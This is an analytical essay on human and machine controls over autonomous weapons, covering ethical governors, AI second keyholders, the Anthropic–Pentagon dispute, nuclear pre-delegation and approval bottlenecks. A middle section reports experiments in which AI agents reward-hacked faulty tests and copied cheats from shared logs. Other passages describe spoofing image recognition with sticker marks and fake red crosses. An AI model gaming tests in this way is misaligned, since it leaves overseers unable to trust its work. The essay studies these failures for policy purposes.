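Lawyers have long objected that the law of war does not reduce to rules a computer can apply. An attack is disproportionate if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, and no formula settles what "excessive" means. Arkin's five levels of necessity do not solve this problem, because someone has to choose the level. The objection is much weaker against software that only vetoes an attack when it detects a red cross. But software would still have trouble recognizing some protected people, such as a wounded soldier who is no longer fighting.

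*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* sets out the objection that autonomous weapons may be too unreliable to meet the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies that such critics misunderstand this duty and define autonomous weapons too broadly. A veto does not depend on which side is right, because the officer who orders the attack remains responsible for making the distinction.

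Sensor errors are harder to guard against, partly because Arkin's governor relies on much the same sensor data as the software it checks. If the drone's camera mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the governor will probably receive the same false identification. The design also lets the governor draw on outside intelligence, which would help when the link works.

Enemies can also cause errors deliberately. Galliott and Scholz discuss an experiment in which researchers put marks resembling ordinary wear on a stop sign, and image-recognition software took it for a speed-limit sign every time. They reply that a second team found no such errors in software that first had to locate the sign in a whole scene, as a weapon would. Later researchers fooled that kind of software too, so the reply was too optimistic. Galliott and Scholz also propose publishing the veto's code and training images so that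 researchers everywhere can look for weaknesses. An enemy could look for them too, but it would probably obtain a weapon eventually anyway.

An enemy could easily paint a red cross on an ammunition truck. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is illegal, that the weapon would record the incident, and that staff could ask the Red Cross whether the site was genuine. Planners who had confirmed a fake could then attack it, because the veto responds only to *unexpected* signs. This works for a warehouse, but a truck will have moved on by the time anyone answers. Some fakes will therefore succeed, and an army has to decide whether to accept that in order to spare real ambulances.

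The roboticists Dieter Vanderelst and Alan Winfield warned of a different danger in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*. They programmed a robot to help another player in a simple guessing game, then showed that a small change to the code made it compete with or mislead the player instead. To help people, a robot has to predict what will harm them, and those predictions can also be used to harm them.

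A governor has the same weakness, since software that can find hospitals to avoid them can also find them to attack them. Arkin's design requires two people's permission to change the rules that encode the law of war, which would stop a lone insider. Hardware can limit the damage further if the veto's only connection to the weapon is a switch that cuts the firing circuit. Reversing the rules would then make the veto block lawful attacks and allow unlawful ones, but it still could not start an attack by itself.

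### When a refusal kills

Blocking an attack can be more dangerous than allowing it. A missile might be seconds from a ship with 300 sailors aboard. If the veto system mistakes a marking on the missile for a protected sign and blocks the ship's gun, all 300 could die. Soldiers who call for air support when the enemy is about to overrun them face a similar danger if the system blocks the strike.

Arkin's override would not help the ship, because two people cannot read a list of violations and enter codes in ten seconds. One solution is to exempt weapons that fire only at incoming missiles from the veto, since missiles carry no people and are never protected sites such as hospitals. This would not have worked for the Patriot in 2003, because its software classified aircraft as missiles. The exemption would have to depend on evidence that the target really was a missile, such as a speed no aircraft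 can reach.

It is better to run the check before release, when a drone can still keep circling if the check fails. A bomb that is already falling has to land somewhere, so designers would have to give it a safe place to steer to or a way to disarm the warhead, and even an unarmed bomb can kill the person it hits. A late abort is best reserved for things that were not visible earlier.

For attacks on the ground, a reasonable default would be to refuse when nobody on the attacker's own side is in immediate danger, and to allow a quick override when someone is. But units in combat often believe they are in immediate danger, so someone would need to read a record of each override afterward.

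### A second AI as keyholder

The second keyholder could be a general AI model that reads the whole request and looks for mistakes, rather than a fixed list of rules. *Keeping Autonomous Weapons Ethical* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018) mentions an early proposal for fast-acting "AI Guardians" to oversee autonomous weapons. Current models could read a target file faster than any lawyer. But a second model counts as a second keyholder only if it makes different mistakes from the first, since correlated errors can mean that the second key adds no protection.

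In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to test how agents influence one another. The tasks were programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code always failed it. An agent could honestly accept the failure or report the fault, or it could cheat, against its instructions, by writing code to give the answer the faulty test expected.

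In the first experiment, agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94 percent cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Cheating also rose, to 30 of 68, among agents that had seen no cheats but had read one sentence explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. The agents had the same weights and the same rule against cheating, so the difference came from what they had read.

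The experiment most relevant to multi-party authorization added an AI reviewer that ran the same model as the workers. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. But 59 of the 172 workers who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though the record labeled nearly all the cheats they saw as rejected.

A reviewer built on the same model caught almost every violation, at least when the rule was explicit and the violation was visible in the code, which is encouraging for the use of AI as a checker. But the result also suggests that blocking bad proposals may not prevent more of them. If several agents prepare strike requests and can all read a shared log, a rejected request that misdescribed a school as a barracks might teach the others to do the same. The reviewer would then face many more bad requests, and missing even one could allow a wrongful strike.

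Vaid also found that timing affected whether warnings worked. After an honest agent warned its teammates about the faulty test, 20 percent cheated when the record had not labeled the cheat, compared with 82 percent when the record had already marked it as accepted. This suggests that each AI keyholder should record its answer before seeing any other's, and that objections should reach everyone before the first approval does. Keeping rejected requests out of the shared log might also help, but Vaid did not test that.

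Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. The difference between models is a reason to choose the two keyholders from different companies, but not to assume that one company's models are always safer. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model did.

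All of this evidence comes from programming, where cheating means exploiting a test. Nobody has published a comparable experiment with strike requests. Two models from different companies would still rely on the same satellite image and the same outdated database, so using both does not provide separate evidence. An AI second key is most useful when there is too little time for another person to approve the strike and the alternative is no second key at all.

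### The company as keyholder

A company that supplies a model knows more than its customers about how the model was trained and where it fails. Anthropic used that knowledge to set limits. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a court opinion, the company loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for "lethal autonomous warfare".

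In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and the company refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. He made the designation formal on March 3. Anthropic says in its complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic Sues over Supply Chain Risk Designation*, that the department had earlier agreed to the same two conditions.

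The *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes the disagreement. Anthropic said Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department said that it, not a private company, had to decide what its AI tools could safely do.

Each side has a point, because they are talking about different kinds of knowledge. A developer may be the best judge of whether a model can tell a soldier from a farmer, and its test results may include failures that the customer has never seen. But it knows little about a particular battle and is not accountable to voters if that battle is lost. It may also have commercial reasons to approve or refuse.

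Anthropic's restriction was also much narrower than a key to every strike because, like senior review, it applied only to a type of use. It did not stop the military from using Claude, through the Maven system, to help choose targets in Iran, presumably because people still approved the attacks. So even a vendor that kept its restriction on autonomous weapons had no say in the kind of decision that went wrong at Minab.

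The government said it feared that Anthropic would go beyond setting terms. Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic* quotes a government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, who said the company might "manipulate the software" if it disliked what the military was doing. That would be a covert veto, which commanders could not plan around and would discover in the middle of an operation.

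### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that the dispute split into two cases because the Pentagon had labeled the company a risk under two different laws. One case went to a federal trial court in California, and the other went directly to the appeals court in Washington, D.C.

Anthropic has won twice in California, where Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and set aside the designation before her on August 27. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the record behind the measures "slim." Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

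The company has lost twice in the appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). On September 25 it upheld that designation (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority in the 2-to-1 decision found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk of the kind the law covers.

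Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

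The cases concern how far the government may go in punishing or excluding a company that insists on having a say in how armies use AI. Neither court was deciding whether vendors should have that say, or whether Claude is safe enough for autonomous weapons.

The two sides are closer on the right to refuse a deal than the litigation suggests. Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government can simply not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), which criticizes the California decision on behalf of a pro-Trump think tank, also accepts that a company may decline the government's business. It objects to a supplier that sells the military an essential system and then "reserves control" over lawful uses of it.

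That is a sensible place to draw the line. If a company refuses before the sale, the military is free to find another supplier, and nobody's safety depends on the product yet. A company that can refuse during a war threatens positive control, because one decision in an office could disable every unit that uses the model. A hacker who broke into the company's systems could do the same, which is the danger Zittrain saw in radio off switches for tanks.

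### NSPM-11's rule on vendors

The White House memorandum of June 2026, which also ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09, tries to remove that threat. It requires national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval".

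It is unclear how much that last phrase covers. If it applies only to modifications, a vendor is not allowed to have any ability to block or disable a system, even with the government's consent. If it applies to the whole list, the Pentagon could still agree to give a vendor a veto over, for example, a model's use in a new kind of weapon. The first reading seems more natural and fits the memorandum's purpose better.

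A model that its developer has trained to refuse certain requests is a harder case. The developer can't switch anything off after delivery, but the refusals may still prevent a use the military wants. An agency could require the developer to disclose and test the refusals before delivery, so that commanders know what the model will not do.

The rule restricts companies and adversaries, not the government, so it does not forbid all machine vetoes. The Pentagon could have a vendor build a veto, then take sole control of its rules and require two officials to change them, as Arkin proposed. This would keep much of the protection without leaving the vendor a way to interfere in a battle.

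The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including work they do as subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. Breaking Defense noted that an exception could cover Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, which the National Security Agency was using when Trump signed the memorandum.

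## Why does authority to fire move down the chain under time pressure?

*Engagement authority* is the right, assigned to a rank or post, to order an attack on a target. Governments prefer to keep it at senior levels for their most dangerous weapons, but a senior officer's approval is useful only if it arrives in time. If asking takes too long, or an enemy may cut communications, either a subordinate decides or the weapon goes unused. Commanders often deal with this through *pre-delegation*, giving subordinates authority in advance to use weapons under stated conditions.

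### A ship with 85 seconds

In an example with invented numbers, a warship needs permission to shoot at incoming threats. Fleet headquarters takes 4 minutes to answer a request, the captain takes 45 seconds, and the operator at the console takes 5 seconds. An interceptor has to leave the ship at least 15 seconds before impact, so the time available for a decision is the distance at which the radar detects the threat, divided by the threat's speed, minus 15 seconds.

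| Threat | Speed | Detected at | Time to decide | Who can answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attack drone | 50 m/s | 15 km | 285 seconds | Headquarters, captain or operator |
| Cruise missile | 250 m/s | 25 km | 85 seconds | Captain or operator |
| Supersonic missile | 1,000 m/s | 25 km | 10 seconds | Operator only |

If the navy required headquarters to approve every shot, the ship could defend itself against drones but not against missiles.

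Simultaneous attacks push authority down further. If two cruise missiles arrive together and the captain considers each separately, the decisions take 90 seconds, five more than the ship has. An operator considering four supersonic missiles one at a time would need 20 seconds, twice the time available. Someone then has to approve the whole group at once or let the software fire.

The navy could also give the ship more time to decide instead of moving authority down the chain. If an aircraft's radar detects the cruise missile 75 kilometers away, the ship has 285 seconds, which is enough to ask headquarters.

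Early detection doesn't help if the link is down. If jamming blocks one in five requests to fire on drones, headquarters can't approve those shots, however quickly its staff work. The navy has to decide beforehand whether to tell the captain to hold fire when nobody answers or to pre-delegate the authority to shoot.

### Eisenhower's advance permission

American presidents faced this choice with nuclear weapons in the 1950s, when a surprise attack on Washington might have killed everyone entitled to order a response. President Eisenhower's decision stayed secret for decades, and much of the evidence for it comes from the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that gets government records declassified.

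Air defense was the first nuclear mission for which authority was delegated. Eisenhower authorized the use of atomic weapons against attacking bombers in April 1956, and detailed procedures followed in December, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. Bombers approaching the United States might leave no time to consult him. A mistake would also do less harm than in other nuclear missions, because the targets were in the air and mostly far from civilians. Eisenhower called such use "a very much less serious matter", according to the National Security Archive.

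Eisenhower approved broader guidelines in May 1957. In late 1959 he approved instructions for the heads of the Atlantic and European commands and the Strategic Air Command, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). The instructions covered retaliation against the Soviet Union itself, and Eisenhower worked on the wording himself. In a 1958 meeting he objected that giving authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", as Burr recounts in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (2001).

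The declassified records show several limits on the authority:

- The instructions listed the attacks that could justify nuclear use, such as a submarine launching missiles at the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad. A border skirmish did not qualify.
- After an attack on the United States or its forces abroad, a commander had to "make every effort" to consult the president first, as far as the survival of the command allowed.
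- If the enemy had attacked only American forces overseas, the commander could strike the attacking forces but not Soviet territory.
- Eisenhower did not want the commanders to pass the authority to their own subordinates without his specific approval.
- The authority lasted only until the commander could reach the president or a successor.

These limits still left the commander wide discretion. Burr points out that the attack on forces abroad did not have to be nuclear. If Soviet-led armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have started a nuclear war.

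The test for an attack on the United States was also weaker than Eisenhower had wanted. He insisted that a commander must know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had occurred. Under the instructions, the Atlantic commander had to try every available means of communication, but if all of them failed, he could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". Censors have removed much of the document, and the missing pages may have required further proof.

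### What Kennedy and Johnson kept

In January 1961 John F. Kennedy's aide McGeorge Bundy warned the new president that a subordinate might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if Kennedy could not be reached. Kennedy left Eisenhower's instructions in place through the Berlin and Cuban crises. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara also came to distrust them, worrying in January 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Johnson approve an updated version, which Johnson understood to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

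The new version, code-named "Furtherance", applied if a surprise attack had put the president and successors out of reach and a nuclear detonation on American territory was confirmed, according to the National Security Archive (2018). Commanders could then launch an all-out attack on every country allied with Moscow or Beijing, even if China, for example, had done nothing.

By then the main nuclear war plan let a president leave China out of an attack, but the instructions for commanders were not updated to match until October 1968, as Burr explains in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (2012). For four years, a general acting for a dead president had fewer options than the president would have had. The national security adviser, Walt Rostow, said of the old arrangement, "This was dangerous." Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a limited response against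 the country responsible, and a conventional response to a conventional attack.

Research by Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, indicates that pre-delegation continued at least into the late 1980s. Nobody outside the government knows whether some version of it is still in place.

### Soviet warheads in Cuba

The Soviet Union sent 98 tactical nuclear warheads to Cuba in 1962, for cruise missiles, short-range Luna rockets and bombers, according to the National Security Archive (2013). Soviet units there apparently needed codes from Moscow to fire their longer-range missiles. They could fire the tactical weapons without them, but historians disagree about whether they had permission.

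The written orders differ in how much authority they delegate. In a signed order of September 8, Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky and Matvei Zakharov, chief of the General Staff, told the missile forces to wait for a signal from Moscow (Malinovsky and Zakharov, 1962, *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces*). They let the commander in Cuba, General Issa Pliyev, decide when to use the air defenses, much as Eisenhower had delegated air defense first. A draft with the same date, which Malinovsky never signed, would also have allowed the use of tactical nuclear weapons against an American attack if commanders in Cuba could not contact Moscow.

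General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given commanders this permission orally before they left. Other Soviet veterans have said the same. But *Warsaw Pact*, a study of Soviet-bloc nuclear arrangements, states that Pliyev never had authority over medium-range or tactical nuclear missiles during the crisis.

On October 27, 1962, at the height of the crisis, Malinovsky cabled Pliyev that Moscow did "categorically confirm" a ban on using nuclear weapons without its orders (*Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*). The National Security Archive reads this as indirect support for Gribkov's account, since Moscow evidently feared that somebody might fire. But "confirm" could also mean that the ban already existed, so the cable is consistent with both accounts.

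Even clear limits on who may order fire can be breached in a crisis. On October 27, 1962, a Soviet air-defense missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Moscow had delegated the decision to fire to General Pliyev, but two of his deputies reportedly gave the order after failing to reach him.

### Pakistan's short-range missiles

A current dispute over delegating authority to fire concerns the Nasr, a nuclear-capable missile with a range of about 60 kilometers that Pakistan first tested in 2011. It is meant to deter India from a quick, shallow armored invasion. A column advancing at 20 kilometers an hour would take two and a half hours to go 50 kilometers, even without resistance, so Pakistan's leaders would probably have time to approve a launch. But they might not have a working communications link to the launchers, and the launchers might be destroyed before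 approval arrived.

Pakistani officials say they will never delegate the decision to fire nuclear weapons. *Pakistan's Tactical Nuclear Weapons and Their Impact on Stability* (Ahmed, 2016) describes a 12-character code for each weapon. The National Command Authority, the country's top nuclear body, would send the code to a field commander only after deciding to fire. Adil Sultan, an official in the division that manages the weapons, saw no value in handing them to local commanders early.

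Other Pakistani experts doubt this would last in a war. Zafar Nawaz Jaspal, a political scientist, thinks field commanders should have the authority because the threat would otherwise not be credible. Naeem Salik, a retired brigadier who worked on nuclear policy, expects battlefield weapons to create pressure for pre-delegation and considers that dangerous.

Khan (2019), a retired brigadier, describes in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* three courses Pakistan could take in a crisis. It could deploy complete weapons with "partial pre-delegation", meaning standing instructions for what to do if communications break down. It could deploy the parts separately and have units assemble them on orders, which would be safer but might leave the units unready for a surprise attack. Or it could keep everything in storage, which would be the most stable choice but would weaken deterrence.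 Khan thinks the second course is highly unlikely and that the system could tilt toward partial pre-delegation.

The codes make this dispute more concrete than the one over Cuba. If the locks work as officials describe, a spoken promise of authority would not be enough to let a commander fire, because headquarters would also have to send the code early. But outsiders can't inspect the locks, and Khan says only that Pakistani warheads "likely" have codes.

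A constitutional amendment in November 2025 led Pakistan to create a single National Strategic Command for its nuclear forces, and General Aamer Raza became its first commander in July 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *PM promotes Gen Aamer Raza to four-star rank* (2026). An analysis in South Asian Voices describes a shift from tactical nuclear weapons toward conventional long-range rockets. If that continues, Pakistan will have less reason to pre-delegate launch authority. Asia Times emphasizes continuity, since the prime minister still chairs the National Command Authority. Neither account explains what a Nasr battery would do if it lost contact with its commanders.

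### When leaders have time to ask

Better communications can also move authority up. During the Vietnam War, President Johnson and a few advisers chose many of the targets in North Vietnam at Tuesday lunches in the White House. In the 1999 Kosovo war, several NATO governments reviewed sensitive targets before alliance aircraft bombed them. Most of these were fixed targets, such as bridges and power stations, so there was time to review them.

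Johnson chose those targets in the same years that he let generals hold advance authority to use nuclear weapons. He had good reason to treat the decisions differently, because the response to a nuclear attack, unlike a strike on the bridge, perhaps could not be delayed.

Time pressure does not explain every change. The level of approval required for American strikes on terrorism suspects outside war zones has risen and fallen while the technology stayed much the same. In 2013 President Obama required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and senior officials from several departments reviewed the names. Drones that could watch a house for days made this slow review possible. In 2017 President Trump dropped the high-level review of individual strikes and let commanders act within approved plans for each country. President Biden required White House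 approval again in 2021 and issued lasting rules in 2022. The second Trump administration then lowered the level of approval, as Allam reported.

Each president could reach the same commanders over the same communication links, but they differed over how much risk of civilian deaths to accept and how many chances to attack they were willing to miss. A government that says it delegates because of urgency should therefore be able to show how long approval takes and how often targets escape during that time.

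### Israel after October 7

Authority can also move down because senior officers have too many decisions to make, even if each one is quick. At 1 p.m. on October 7, 2023, hours after Hamas attacked, Israel's military leadership gave mid-ranking officers new powers to approve air strikes, as Kingsley reported in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (2024), a New York Times investigation. These officers could attack a wide range of military targets even if a strike endangered up to 20 civilians.

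The military also removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could put at risk each day, according to a summary in Dawn. The new limit on each strike did not cap the daily total, so an officer could stay within it while approving ten strikes in a day that were each expected to endanger 15 civilians, or 150 in total.

The Times illustrated the effect of the change with data from the monitoring group Airwars, which recorded 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The figures can't separate the effect of the new rules from that of other factors, such as the scale of the bombing and the crowding of Gaza. The military acknowledged changing its rules but said its methods complied with the law.

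A large campaign can generate more proposed strikes than a senior officer has time to review. At 10 minutes per strike, one officer working around the clock can review 144 a day. If staff propose 300, more than half will have to wait. The army can add senior reviewers, attack fewer targets or let lower ranks approve strikes.

Software that proposes targets faster makes the queue longer, so AI can move authority down the chain without making any decision to fire.

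### When the last keyholder is a machine

Even the person at the bottom of the chain of command may have too little time to press a button. A captain who puts a Phalanx gun in automatic mode delegates the firing decision to software in advance.

Delegating authority to software is in one way easier to control than Eisenhower's delegation. He had to trust that several generals, thousands of miles apart, would read his instructions as he meant them. Software applies the same criteria every time, and a crew can test those criteria before a war and switch the software off in a second.

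Even when every written condition was met, Eisenhower's commanders could still suspect a mistake and telephone another headquarters or wait ten minutes. The Phalanx can't do this, and neither could the Patriot software that classified a friendly aircraft as a missile. The conditions written for such systems therefore have to be much more exact than a president's instructions to a general.

The ship in the example could limit automatic fire to objects faster than 900 meters a second, a speed that almost no aircraft reaches. It could then fire automatically at the supersonic missile, but would still need the captain's or operator's approval to fire at slower objects. This would protect airliners and most fighters, but the crew would have to approve fire against a mass attack by slower cruise missiles. A captain who expects such an attack might lower the speed limit for an hour in one direction,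 after checking that no friendly aircraft are due there. The rule would not prevent automatic fire at a false track that appeared to move as fast as a missile, like the one that preceded the F/A-18 shootdown in 2003.

### The counter-drone memos

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's recent memos on shooting down drones mainly concern the approvals needed to buy and field equipment, rather than the authority to fire. Vincent reported that the first memo, dated September 28, 2026 and released in October, aimed to speed up radio-frequency permissions, weapon safety reviews and approvals to connect systems to military networks. Network approvals that take months should take days or weeks for systems that have passed their tests.

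Under the updated memo, dated November 5, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo also covers how completed legal reviews reach the department's lawyers. Neither account mentions a change in who may give the order to fire at a drone.

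The memo could still affect such decisions indirectly. "Employ" might cover requests to use a jammer at a particular base as well as requests to install one. An official who refuses must now report the risk of doing nothing, but Vincent describes no similar duty to record the risks of approving, such as interference with civilian aircraft. Officials will probably refuse less often if they have to justify only their refusals.

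### Taking authority back

Most of these delegations were meant for emergencies, but several outlasted the conditions that produced them. The authority Eisenhower delegated lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president, which limited its use in a war. The known text of his instructions sets no end date for the arrangement as a whole. The instructions remained largely unchanged for almost nine years, although McNamara thought them dangerous for more than half that time. An expiry date would have forced each president to decide whether to renew them.

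Reporting makes it possible to notice when a delegation has gone wrong. A February 1957 draft required commanders to tell the president immediately after using a nuclear weapon, according to The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Draft). Such a report would have helped Eisenhower stop a war from growing, but it would have come too late to correct the first mistake. Reports from exercises, including reports of false alarms and failed calls, could reveal problems earlier.

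Secrecy made it almost impossible for outsiders to correct the instructions. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read them and certify that they had shown them to nobody else. When Republican candidate Barry Goldwater raised the subject in the 1964 election, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. Governments may have to hide the exact triggers from an enemy, but a legislature can review them in private.

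A superior can also revoke authority by message, as Malinovsky perhaps did on October 27. But the message requires working communications, and superiors pre-delegate authority largely in case communications fail. A code is also hard to take back. If Pakistan's leaders sent one to a missile battery and then changed their minds, the commander would still know it, and someone might have to reach the weapon to change the code.

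An expiry time, like the one in the brigade's signed drone authorization, takes effect without a message. A ship's automatic mode could work the same way, returning to operator approval after 30 minutes unless the captain renewed it. The system would have to warn the crew several minutes beforehand so the change did not surprise them during an attack.

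## How much speed and fighting power do these controls cost?

A second approval can slow each attack, limit how many targets a unit can handle, make weapons depend on a radio link and delay new weapons. Few controls have all four effects. For example, a Pentagon review doesn't add to the time a crew needs to shoot down a missile, and requiring a second officer in a control van doesn't delay the next model of drone. The evidence is uneven, with many claims about drones but almost no public data on how long senior review takes.

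### Delay per engagement

The harm from a delay depends mostly on how soon the target will leave. If a target is equally likely to leave at any moment and stays for an average time T, the chance that it leaves during a delay t is 1 − e^(−t/T). For howitzers that stay in place for ten minutes on average, an extra 20-second check loses about 3 percent of them, a two-minute wait 18 percent and a half-hour wait 95 percent. For bunkers that stay in use for a year on average, a two-hour wait loses about one in 4,400.

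Two hours is a realistic figure for approval by several parties. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* reports that new software let the corps run its Sensitive Target Approval and Review process within two hours. This is the corps's own account of an exercise, and approval might take longer in combat. Two hours would be quick enough for the bunker but far too slow for the howitzer.

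Missile defense has the least time to spare, but few engagement times are public. The best figures come from accident investigations, such as four minutes for the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down and either 10 seconds or one minute (the figure is disputed) for the British Tornado. These engagements went wrong, so their times may not be typical.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule, and time-critical defensive systems would be exempt. Attackers would lose little speed, since a small attack drone flying at 25 meters a second covers only 125 meters in five seconds. But the pause might not improve their decisions much either. According to anonymous accounts of Israel's Lavender system, officers with 20 seconds per name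 did little more than confirm that the target was a man.

### Sixty drones in five minutes

A delay that is harmless with one target can be dangerous when targets arrive faster than people can decide. Suppose a base requires two officers to approve each shot at an attacking drone. They examine each track together for 20 seconds, so a pair can decide on three targets a minute. If 60 drones arrive over five minutes, the base must make 12 decisions a minute, which requires at least four pairs, or eight officers, working without pause.

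With only three cells, the base falls three decisions further behind every minute. By the end of the five minutes, 15 drones still need a decision, and the last one gets it 100 seconds later. A drone flying at 50 meters a second covers 5 kilometers in that time.

Even four cells are enough only if the drones arrive at a steady rate. If 20 arrive in the first minute and the other 40 over the next four minutes, the cells end the first minute eight decisions behind and catch up only as the attack ends.

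Random bunching causes queues even when average demand is below capacity. The table shows a single cell that takes exactly 20 seconds per decision, with targets arriving at random over a long period. The average wait before the cell starts on a target is 20 × ρ / (2 × (1 − ρ)) seconds, where ρ is the fraction of time the cell is busy.

| Targets per minute | Time the cell is busy | Average wait | Distance a 50 m/s drone flies while waiting |
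|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 10 seconds | 0.5 km |
| 2.4 | 80% | 40 seconds | 2 km |
| 2.7 | 90% | 90 seconds | 4.5 km |
| 2.85 | 95% | 190 seconds | 9.5 km |
| 3 | 100% | Keeps growing | No limit |

Keeping staff busy 95 percent of the time instead of 80 adds less than one target every two minutes but makes the average wait almost five times as long. A staff that is nearly always busy therefore looks efficient on an ordinary day but will cope badly with a small surge.

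Targets wait less when several cells share one queue, because whichever cell is free takes the next target. With five cells and 12 targets a minute arriving at random, the average wait would be about 6 seconds. So the base can avoid most of the queue with two more officers, if it has them.

The second key accounts for much of this burden. If eight officers each approved shots alone, at the same speed, they could clear 24 targets a minute, and the attack would keep them busy only half the time. Working in pairs, they have no time to spare.

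The base could also approve targets in groups. If the drones arrive in clusters of five, 12 decisions cover all 60, and a single cell would be busy 80 percent of the time. But if a friendly aircraft has strayed into a cluster, one hasty approval would authorize firing on it too. If drones arrive above a certain rate, the base can only let each officer approve alone or let software fire. Horowitz (2025) reports in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that Phalanx operators let the software fire when there are more threats than a person can track.

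### The staff that Maven saves

Software can reduce the burden by doing the work that comes before a decision. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used the Pentagon's Maven system to match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. The corps needed about 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000.

Probasco's team interviewed participants and watched one exercise, so this is better evidence than a manufacturer's claims. But the team compared exercises with a war, and it measured efficiency. A fast targeting cell can still make bad decisions, as the hurried strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 showed.

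Army leaders also hoped that Maven would let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If all 20 people did nothing but decide, each could spend 72 seconds on a decision, or 36 seconds if two people had to examine every target.

Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, which summarizes reporting by the journalist Katrina Manson, gives a figure of 5,000 targets a day, but this may be an estimate of capacity rather than a count of strikes. An anonymous official told Manson that image recognition had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models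 had made it another five times faster, which together would raise 100 targets a day to 5,000.

These gains are large enough to allow a second reviewer for each target. Checking the 1,000 targets struck on the first day against a recent image and a separate source, at ten minutes per target, would have taken about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. At 5,000 targets a day it would take 104 people, still only about a twentieth of the 2003 staff. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that before such software people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. An army could use some of the time saved to check targets such as the school in Minab, instead of using all of it to attack more targets.

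### What a radio link costs

A distant approver who wants to see the target needs a working link to the drone. The war in Ukraine provides the most evidence on the drawbacks of relying on this link, because jamming often cuts it as a drone nears its target. With *terminal guidance*, software steers the last part of the flight, so the drone can continue without its pilot.

Most of the published hit rates are estimates, predictions or sales claims:

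- **Without terminal guidance.** A Ukrainian official told Reuters in July 2024 that most units flying small drones by camera hit 30 to 50 percent of their targets, and new pilots as few as 10 percent. The official blamed mainly jamming, according to the Christian Science Monitor, which carried the story.
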